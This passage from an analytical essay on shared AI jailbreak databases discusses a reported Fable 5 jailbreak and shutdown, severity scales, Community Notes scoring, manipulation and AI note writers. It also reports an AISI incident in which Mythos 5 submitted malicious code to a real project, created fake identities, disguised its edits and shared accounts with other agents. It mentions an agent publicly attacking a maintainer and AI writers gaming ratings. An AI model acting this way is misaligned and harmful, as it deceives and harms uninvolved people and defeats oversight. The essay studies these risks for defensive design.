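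That is surely too pessimistic, since a shareholder can disagree with a company it partly owns. The earlier formula for correlated errors can be extended to cover partial dependence. If ρ<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between the errors of companies i and j, averaging the ratings of n equally accurate companies reduces random error as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{n + 2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}}$$

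independent ones. Four pairs have ownership ties: Amazon and Anthropic, Google and Anthropic, Microsoft and Anthropic, and Microsoft and OpenAI. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5 and the others have none, the six companies are worth 36/(6 + 4) = 3.6 independent raters. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure.

### The Fable 5 report

In June 2026, one member of the Forum reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, a model made by another member, Anthropic, and the US government restricted the model within days. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, at the same time, but only to selected partners for defensive security work.

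Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly shared the findings with Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the issue with US officials. It is unclear whether Amazon used the Forum's channel to tell Anthropic.

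On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about its report, according to sources quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon would only say that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. AiNews cautioned that the available reporting didn't establish who started the discussion or how it affected the government's decision.

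According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

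The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after what CyberScoop describes as weeks of negotiation. Fable 5 became available again the next day with a new safeguard against the jailbreak.

### Why a working jailbreak was hard to judge

Both sides accepted that Amazon's technique worked. They disagreed about how dangerous it was.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's tests of whether weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, agreed after Anthropic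 showed her the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

Government officials seem to have focused on the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the issue so that Fable could return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

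These positions are closer than they sound. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not especially dangerous. But a gap in the safeguards around a very capable model could matter more than the first answers someone gets through it, and the model had been public for only a few days. Anthropic replied that many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock only one behavior. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a range of harmful behaviors, and by June 30 nobody had found one for Fable 5.

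A reputation score would not have settled this. Amazon had a verified identity, expert researchers and a technique that worked, so any reasonable system would have rated its report as trustworthy. Anthropic knew the safeguards better than anyone, but it was judging its own product. The calls from other companies are also hard to interpret, because Axios doesn't specify whether those companies had confirmed the jailbreak by rerunning it or had only heard about it. If they had only heard about it, their calls added almost no evidence.

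Amazon's interests don't explain its conduct either. It had invested in Anthropic and hosted its models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. It might also have gained, because it had competing AI models, and as a cloud provider with government customers it had good reason to report a security risk quickly. No public evidence shows that Amazon acted in bad faith. The episode shows that a shareholder won't necessarily protect a company it has invested in, which is somewhat reassuring about the independence of the Forum's members.

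In response to the report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Even before the report, Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and considers the Amazon jailbreak an intrusion into that margin.

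A shared database could do harm even if every reported jailbreak worked. Suppose a company tests a rival's model, picks out twenty trivial jailbreaks and reports each as urgent. The rival may have to block more harmless requests to close the gaps, and lose customers as a result. A system that looks for false complaints wouldn't catch this, because the jailbreaks do work. The database would also need a way to rate how much each jailbreak matters.

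### Grading the jailbreak instead of the reporter

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on scores for four things:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
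- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little work and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have been rated CJS-0.

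The rating depends heavily on which tools the assessors compare against. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. In the Fable 5 dispute, a government official could accept the scale and still reject Anthropic's rating, for example by arguing that the technique might also reveal flaws that weaker models can't find.

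Adding the scores also has a drawback. A jailbreak with scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total as one with 1, 2, 2 and 2, although only the first gives experts dangerous help. Assessors can correct for this by raising the final level, but they can never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix the problem soon. This discretion is a sensible precaution when the assessors are neutral, but a competitor could use it to exaggerate a jailbreak's severity.

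The reporter's standing still matters under this scale. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so somebody has to decide which reporters to trust. The rule may also discourage discretion, since researchers who keep a finding confidential get a lower rating for it than those who publish. Researchers already have trouble getting developers to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of reports about their own models and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers and knows them well, but even FAR.AI has no guarantee that they will act on its findings.

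Anthropic drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It also grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, and Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The Forum's scale has the advantage that no single company controls it, but members would still be grading jailbreaks of their own models.

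Asking members with a conflict of interest to step aside wouldn't solve this. If the jailbreak affected Anthropic's model, Anthropic and its investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all have to leave the panel. The remaining members would be Meta and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic and might benefit from a high rating. If the investors stayed, most of the panel would have a financial reason to prefer a low rating.

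Outsiders could do the grading instead. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and match its response to the result. The government already has capable testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By Anthropic's account, they tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". But the government isn't always neutral. ITPro notes that shortly before the Fable 5 episode, the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and senior officials had clashed publicly with its leadership. A nonprofit such as FAR.AI is further from that dispute, though it works with the developers whose models it ranks.

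A common scale would at least make bias easier to measure. Suppose a developer rates jailbreaks of its own models at an average of CJS-1, while outside testers rate the same jailbreaks at CJS-2. The operator could then give less weight to the developer's ratings of its own models and still use its ratings of others. The operator could also identify companies that consistently exaggerate their rivals' flaws. Both checks would need perhaps dozens of jailbreaks that outsiders have also graded, so they wouldn't help much in the first months.

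### How honest majorities fail without a conspiracy

Rival AI developers could cause a majority to fail just by having similar interests, without the secret agreement to cheat that is usually assumed.

Suppose a jailbreak, like the two that CERT/CC described, works on several companies' models, including those of four of the six members. A high severity rating could bring all four bad publicity, expensive repairs or even a shutdown. Each has a reason to rate the jailbreak a little too low, and together they outvote the other two. The same six members might rate a jailbreak fairly if it affected only one company.

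Members may also withhold findings. Suppose a good set of examples for training a classifier costs $1 million to build and would save each of the six companies $400,000. The set is worth $2.4 million to the group, but no company would build it just for itself. A company that builds one anyway can keep its advantage by not sharing it. A reputation system can't easily punish this, because it scores what contributors submit and has no record of what they leave out.

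The Forum also warns that information sharing loses its value quickly if participants expect it to bring them penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted about 19 days and followed a report that Anthropic considered minor. A developer that discovers a similar jailbreak in its own model might now hesitate to tell five other companies, any of which could alert the government. The Forum therefore recommends that sharing information not automatically create a duty to report it to regulators.

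Large developers could also support rules that are hard on small ones. Suppose every member of a database must run a certain classifier and have staff available around the clock, at a cost of $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Even if all six members honestly believed the requirement was necessary, their agreement would be weak evidence that it is, because they can all afford it and the companies that can't afford it have no vote.

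Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for AI safety without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Large companies have the most experience with serious misuse, so it would be strange to write standards without them. A database could let these companies propose requirements and give smaller developers a separate vote on the costs.

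### What keeps the members honest

The members also have good reasons to cooperate, because they expect to deal with each other for years and a company that cheats could lose access to everyone else's findings. Suppose membership is worth $10 million a year to a company that expects the pool to last another five years. Expulsion would cost it $50 million. If the others have a 10% chance of discovering that it has withheld a finding, the expected cost of withholding is $5 million, so the company should share any finding that is worth less than $5 million to keep private. If the chance is 1%, the figure drops to $500,000. Repeated dealings therefore deter misconduct that others can see, such as submitting a bad rule, much better than they deter withholding findings.

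Companies also share some of the risk from misuse. A company that withholds a rule may suffer along with its competitors, and a serious attack with any model could bring restrictions on the whole industry. The controls of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic, but an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Every developer that expects to reach that level has an interest in showing that the industry can handle jailbreaks responsibly.

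Legal liability can both encourage and discourage disclosure. A company that hid a dangerous flaw could face lawsuits or penalties if somebody exploited it. But a shared report is written proof that the company knew about the flaw, which is a reason to keep quiet until a fix is ready. A time-limited embargo like the one in the clearinghouse proposal would make disclosure safer.

The aftermath of the Fable 5 report is mildly encouraging. Within three weeks, Anthropic and Amazon were reviewing the evidence and drafting a severity scale together. They had too much shared business to break off relations, and the same ownership ties that reduce the number of independent votes probably helped. The members also exchange jailbreak collections, so competition doesn't prevent sharing altogether. An honest majority among the six seems a reasonable assumption for jailbreaks that other companies can rerun,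 but it is much less safe for severity ratings and for false-positive counts that only the reporting company can check.

### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that share information must be careful not to restrict competition. The Forum built legal and technical systems to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, but its members want clearer limits. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee on June 4 that companies needed clear guidance on what security information they could share under antitrust and export control law. The government put Fable 5 under export controls eight days later.

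A rule database is probably safest if it passes on jailbreaks and lets each company decide how to respond. An agreement that all members will block the same requests is riskier, because it limits how their products can differ. Excluding a contributor may be riskier still. If five large developers vote to expel a smaller competitor because of its low reputation score, the competitor could call it a boycott, and the database's operators would have to show that the score measured the quality of the competitor's rules. Their case would be stronger if they had published the scoring method in advance and left the decision to staff who don't work for any member.

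## Community Notes: agreement across opposed groups, and AI-written notes

Companies with similar interests can all be wrong in the same direction, so agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who usually disagree. X (formerly Twitter) applies this idea in Community Notes, where volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. The program began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. By June 2025, about 1.15 million people had rated 1.9 million notes, and Facebook and TikTok had started similar programs with the same core algorithm.

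### How the scoring works

At first, Birdwatch published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Researchers warned that a coordinated group could abuse this rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that replaced it. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

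Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i<sub>u</sub> is this rater's leniency, and i<sub>n</sub> is the note's own helpfulness. The last two terms are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm finds the values of all the terms that best reproduce past ratings, without labels for which raters are on the left or the right.

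The algorithm also penalizes large values by adding to the prediction error 0.15 times the square of each of the first three terms, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor. It therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible, and only the remaining approval raises i<sub>n</sub>. The basic condition for publishing a note is that i<sub>n</sub> exceeds 0.4 and f<sub>n</sub> lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In practice a note also needs about ten ratings.

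Suppose μ is 0.17, roughly its value on X's full data, and raters on the two sides have average leniency and viewpoint factors of 1 and −1. If a hundred people on one side all rate a note as helpful, the note's two terms must account for the remaining 0.83 of each rating. The penalty on i<sub>n</sub> is five times as heavy as the one on f<sub>n</sub>, so the best fit gives i<sub>n</sub> a sixth of the 0.83, or 0.14, and f<sub>n</sub> the other 0.69. The note would stay hidden even with a million more ratings from the same side.

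Eight of the ten raters on each side call a second note helpful. Viewpoint can't explain these ratings, so f<sub>n</sub> is zero and i<sub>n</sub> is 0.63. X publishes this note, although it has 16 supporters and the first note has 100.

The limit on f<sub>n</sub> matters when raters lean only mildly. If the hundred one-sided raters had viewpoint factors of 0.4, the first note's i<sub>n</sub> would be 0.46, which is high enough for it to be shown, but its f<sub>n</sub> would be 0.92, which is over the limit, so it would stay hidden.

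Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared the two methods in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, and people who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. Republicans rated the new selection about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated it about three points more helpful.

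### How raters and writers earn and lose standing

Contributors need at least six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). At first they can only rate notes. Social Media Today reports that they can write notes after earning a "Rating Impact" of 5 by helping to identify good and bad notes before the community has reached a verdict.

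The algorithm runs twice. The first run produces provisional verdicts, and the second leaves out raters who disagreed with them too often. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula for a rater's score:

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

Here t is the number of ratings that count toward the score, s is how many of them matched the final verdict, and h is how many notes the rater approved that others widely considered abusive. Raters need a score of at least 0.66. Someone who matched 90 of 100 verdicts scores 0.9, but approving three abusive notes would lower the score to 0.6 and exclude the rater.

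Only ratings made before the verdict and within 48 hours of the note's creation count toward this score. X publishes all ratings after 48 hours, so without the limit a program could raise its score by copying them, as Hughes feared with Razor.

Writers need about five notes with a "helpful" verdict for every one with a "not helpful" verdict, or their ratings stop counting. Deleting a failed note doesn't repair their record. These rules removed roughly half of all raters and ratings in the 2022 data.

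### Useful notes that nobody sees

X published only 8.3% of submitted notes from January 2021 to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts the share at 10.9%.

Many of the hidden notes are presumably bad, so these figures don't measure how many useful ones X loses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024) looked at misleading claims about US elections. X never showed ordinary users the accurate note on 74% of the posts that had one. The Center campaigns against online misinformation, and election claims are unusually divisive, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

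Truong and colleagues estimated what share of helpful notes the algorithm hides by running X's published code on simulated raters and notes, so they knew which notes were helpful. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. They then simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes with the uneven pattern of ratings found on X, where many notes get only a few ratings. In this case, the algorithm usually hid more than 40% of the helpful notes, even though every rater was honest. A rule database with few ratings per rule would probably have similar losses.

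### Attempts to manipulate the ratings

In the same study, some raters deliberately voted against helpful notes. When about 12% of raters always did this, only unhelpful notes were published. The filter for bad raters worked well at lower shares, but at 12% the saboteurs moved the provisional verdicts so far that their own ratings seemed accurate.

Coordinated saboteurs who opposed only notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. In polarized populations, or when raters chose notes mainly from one side, as few as 5% could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes. The method therefore needs much more than a simple majority of raters to be honest. On X, 5% of all raters would be about 58,000 people, though a smaller group could be enough to suppress just a few notes.

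Some evidence suggests that people have tried to manipulate Community Notes in practice. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found a coordinated network that supported Britain's Conservative Party. Notes disappeared unusually often from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. It is unclear who ran the network.

Columbia Journalism Review describes a cruder attempt. A note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The person who posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and it lost that status about a day later. The subscribers may not have caused the change, since a note's status can also change as ordinary ratings come in. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this Telegram channel and another.

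### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X admitted the first AI note writer. Anyone may run one from an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and isn't already a Community Notes contributor. X announced that AI writers would have to earn the ability to write notes and "can gain and lose capabilities over time", according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*.

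In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain that a new writer first submits 50 notes that nobody else sees, and software checks them. At least 95% must contain working links, and at least 98% must pass a test for harassment. A third check uses a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful.

This test is fairly easy. Of the 65 accounts that started, 13 never submitted 50 notes, five failed the third check and 47 passed, though 15 of those never published anything for rating. Selection happens mainly afterwards, through a daily quota based on the writer's "hit rate", which is the share of its recent notes with a "helpful" verdict minus the share with a "not helpful" one. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. By the same measure, human writers average 1.4%.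 AI writers can also choose only from lists of posts that users have questioned, and they need a good record to see the longer lists.

People still do all the rating. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes, argued for this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* before the launch. They argue that people trust a note because of who judged it, not who wrote it. If AI also did the judging, the program might become another form of top-down fact-checking, which many people distrust. They add that X must therefore make sure each rater is a distinct human.

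X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, counting those by both humans and AI. Most of the AI notes come from the Community Writer, which X's team runs under the same rules as outsiders. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the published ones, while using only 22% of the ratings. It needs fewer ratings partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three people have rated them.

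No person had written a note on 42% of the posts that had a published note. Miller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note. It could also mean that nobody else had noticed the post, or that some volunteers had stopped writing.

An outside test, reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), had more mixed results. X published 13% of the notes by the researchers' own AI writer and 18% of those by people, but raters rejected only 1.1% of the AI's notes, compared with 4.1% of the human ones. The publication rates are hard to compare because the AI's notes came later and so collected fewer ratings.

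Although the AI note-writing program is open, a few operators now write most of its notes. In the program's early months, Columbia Journalism Review counted eight AI accounts that wrote 5% to 10% of the visible notes each day. By 2026, Indicator was attributing half of the published notes to eight accounts, and described their operators as hobbyists and researchers. But *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six dominant accounts.

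Quotas also apply per account, which gives operators a reason to open several. Five accounts with hit rates of 10% could together submit 250 notes a day. A rule database should set quotas per operator instead.

### Notes optimized to please raters

Li and colleagues identified the main risks in advance. One, which they call "helpfulness hacking", is that AI writers that optimize for ratings may learn to produce persuasive, seemingly neutral notes that are wrong. Better models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Notes might converge on one bland, inoffensive style. Too many notes could exhaust the raters, and human writers might lose interest.

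The Community Writer is exposed to the first of these risks because it optimizes for approval at nearly every stage. X trained one of its models on what people had found helpful, another model picks the draft most likely to succeed, and a third rejects drafts that raters would probably dislike. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute, with raters divided into three groups by viewpoint. However, one component compares a note's claims about images and videos with screenshots of its sources, which should catch some errors.

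Miller and colleagues measure the quality of notes by their ratings, so their results can't show whether ratings have become a worse guide to accuracy. They cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, but that study dates from 2024, before AI writers joined. Checking a random sample of published AI notes by hand would be a better test.

An AI that writes misuse-detection rules could learn to please raters in the same way, for example by attaching an alarming description to a rule that blocks little. It could also stick to easy cases to keep its hit rate high. Indicator found that the most active Community Notes contributor was a security startup, Web3 Antivirus, which automatically posts notes on cryptocurrency scams. Such notes are useful, but a quota based only on acceptance gives no extra credit for harder cases.

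A rule database could require an AI writer's first 50 rules to pass tests on harmless prompts and known jailbreaks, so it wouldn't need a model that predicts what raters will like.

### Which groups would have to agree on a rule

For misuse rules, the opposed groups might be AI developers, companies that deploy their models in products, and researchers whose harmless work the rules block. A developer that fears another Fable 5 shutdown may want to block too much, while a chemist who gets refusals every day may want to block too little. They also see different evidence, since the developer knows about the attacks and the chemist knows about the false positives. If both approve a rule, it probably catches misuse without hindering much research. A large company also couldn't win by adding more employees to its own side, or by adding more money, as it could in a stake-weighted vote.

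However, X's formula would need changes because it places everyone on a single line, and three groups that all disagree with one another don't fit on a line. Suppose it puts developers at one end, researchers at the other and deployers in the middle, with ten raters in each group. A rule that all the developers and researchers approve and all the deployers reject would get an i<sub>n</sub> of 0.49 and an f<sub>n</sub> of zero, so it would pass and could block the deployers' customers.

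A second viewpoint factor would help if there were enough ratings to estimate it. Assigning each contributor to a group and requiring, say, 60% approval in every group would be simpler, but five hostile raters in a group of ten could then veto any rule. The operator would also have to decide where to put companies like Google, which develops models, deploys them and employs researchers. If Google could vote in all three groups, its approval would look like agreement between opponents.

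### If all raters share a blind spot

The formula treats agreement across viewpoints as helpfulness, whatever the reason for the agreement. If ten raters on each side approve a rule, it gets an i<sub>n</sub> of 0.82, whether the rule is sound or all twenty raters missed the same flaw. For example, the rule may block ordinary medical questions in a language none of them speaks.

Opposed interests don't protect against this, because a developer and a chemist who usually disagree may both know no Swahili. Reviewers may also ask the same AI model to assess the rule, and 20 approvals could then rest on one judgment. Tests on harmless prompts in many languages would catch some of these flaws. The operator could also add a group likely to have different knowledge, such as hospitals or translators.

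### If attackers join both sides

Raters' viewpoints are estimated from their past ratings, so an attacker can fake a viewpoint by choosing how to vote. Half of the attacker's accounts vote with one side for a few weeks, the other half vote with the other side, and then all vote together on the target. The following table shows how many accounts this takes when ten honest raters on each side all agree about a rule. It uses the same values as the earlier example and assumes the filter for bad raters doesn't remove any of the attacker's accounts.

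| Attacker's aim | Accounts on one side only | Accounts split between both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a rule that all 20 honest raters approve | 60 | 16 |
| Publish a rule that all 20 honest raters reject | Impossible | 28 |

Requiring agreement across groups therefore protects very well against a bad rule that only one side supports. It protects much less well against an attacker patient enough to join both sides, and the Conservative network seems to have found a way around the requirement on X.

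The operator can look for accounts that usually disagree but agree on a few rules, though honest opponents will sometimes do the same. A simulation by Truong and colleagues suggests that a sudden drop in approvals is another warning sign. Coordinated saboteurs in the simulation reduced the share of targeted notes that got published from about 20% to 1%. If rules against one kind of jailbreak suddenly stopped passing, the operator should find out who voted against them.

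### If most raters can't see the rule

Everyone can read a proposed note and follow its links, but a misuse rule may have to stay secret from most raters. Suppose 20 of a database's 200 contributors are cleared to see the most sensitive rules. Half of them would have to rate each rule to reach the ten ratings that a note on X needs in practice. If the shares in the simulation held for such a small group, one to four saboteurs could suppress most of the rules they targeted.

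Raters could instead judge what the rule does. The operator might show them 30 prompts that the rule would block and ask whether each should be blocked. The prompts would be written for this purpose, to avoid exposing customers' conversations. A chemist could then recognize ordinary laboratory questions without seeing the pattern. But the raters would depend on the operator to choose fair examples, and a dishonest rater would still learn something about what the rule catches.

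Secrecy also prevents independent checks. Truong and colleagues could test the algorithm because X publishes its code and ratings. The operators of a closed database could give a few outside researchers access to its voting records without the text of the rules. Those records would be enough to look for accounts that vote together.

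## AI agents as contributors: fake accounts, shared errors and copied cheating

On X, AI note writers join through a separate program, and only people rate the notes. A rule database may not be able to separate agents from people as clearly. An agent can open an ordinary account, submit rules around the clock and vote on other agents' rules. Agents weaken three assumptions behind reputation systems: that a good record takes effort to earn, that reviewers make their mistakes independently, and that contributors will keep behaving as they have before.

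### Two years of good work on XZ Utils

The best-known case of a patient attacker predates capable AI agents and involved XZ Utils, a compression program included in most Linux systems. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. Late in 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In the spring of 2022, several accounts with little or no history in the project complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share the work. They were probably sock puppets, fake accounts that one party uses to support itself, though nobody has established who ran them.

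Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden backdoor, which could have given its owner control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor that March while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second longer. By then the two versions had mainly reached test editions of Linux.

Almost any reputation system would have rated Jia Tan highly after two years of sound work. The supporting accounts didn't need a reputation, because they only had to wear down one overworked volunteer.

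An attack like this used to take years of skilled labor for a single target, but agents could pursue many targets at once. If an attacker placed one agent in each of 200 open-source projects and shared databases, and each agent had a 1% chance of gaining unreviewed access within a year, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 87%.

However, agents can't speed up everything. In the Cloudmark example, a thousand accounts needed 22,000 rewards to become trusted, and the supply of new spam limited how fast anyone could earn them. A database that grants trust only for scarce achievements, such as catching a new jailbreak early, would slow agents down in the same way.

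### A model that made its own fake accounts

In July 2026 an agent tried something similar to the XZ attack within days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, it had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

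In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, a tactic known as whitewashing. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

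One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. A reputation score attached to one of these accounts would have passed to agents that had not earned it.

Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised by it, given the internet access and the disabled filters. The setup did contribute, because some of the task prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

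No person wanted these fake accounts, which is worrying for a rule database because defenses against Sybil attacks usually assume a dishonest party who decides whether an attack is worth the effort. The government institute running the agent had nothing to gain, and noticed only when a security alert flagged unusual network traffic.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated tools that could not reach the real internet. They restarted the run from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers asked it about the situation instead, it needed only about four of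 these additions to answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An operator therefore learns little by asking an agent how it would behave. The agent's explanations for its submissions may not help much either. Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred this from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human developers keep. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the claim that the maintainer was simulated.

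The researchers also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it held back, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
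| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it might do so where attacking is easier. In one example, the obstacles for Mythos 5 were getting an email account and passing the test for human users on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Simple sign-up checks can therefore stop some attempts, though Mythos 5 created several identities in the real incident.

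The low rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because these models often suspected they were in an alignment test. AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may behave differently when it thinks they are real.

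Agents can also try to pressure reviewers. Anthropic describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. The operator of a rule database could reduce this risk by not telling contributors who reviewed their rules.

### Nine reviewers with one opinion

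Honest agents can still mislead a database if they share the same errors. Nine independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 98% of the time. Suppose instead that on 60% of rules, chosen at random, all nine give a single shared answer, and on the rest they judge independently. The majority is then right

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.98 \approx 0.87$$

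of the time. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is 0.6 in this example. By the formula used earlier for antivirus vendors, nine reviewers then count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent ones.

Copies of one model can easily be this similar, but different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

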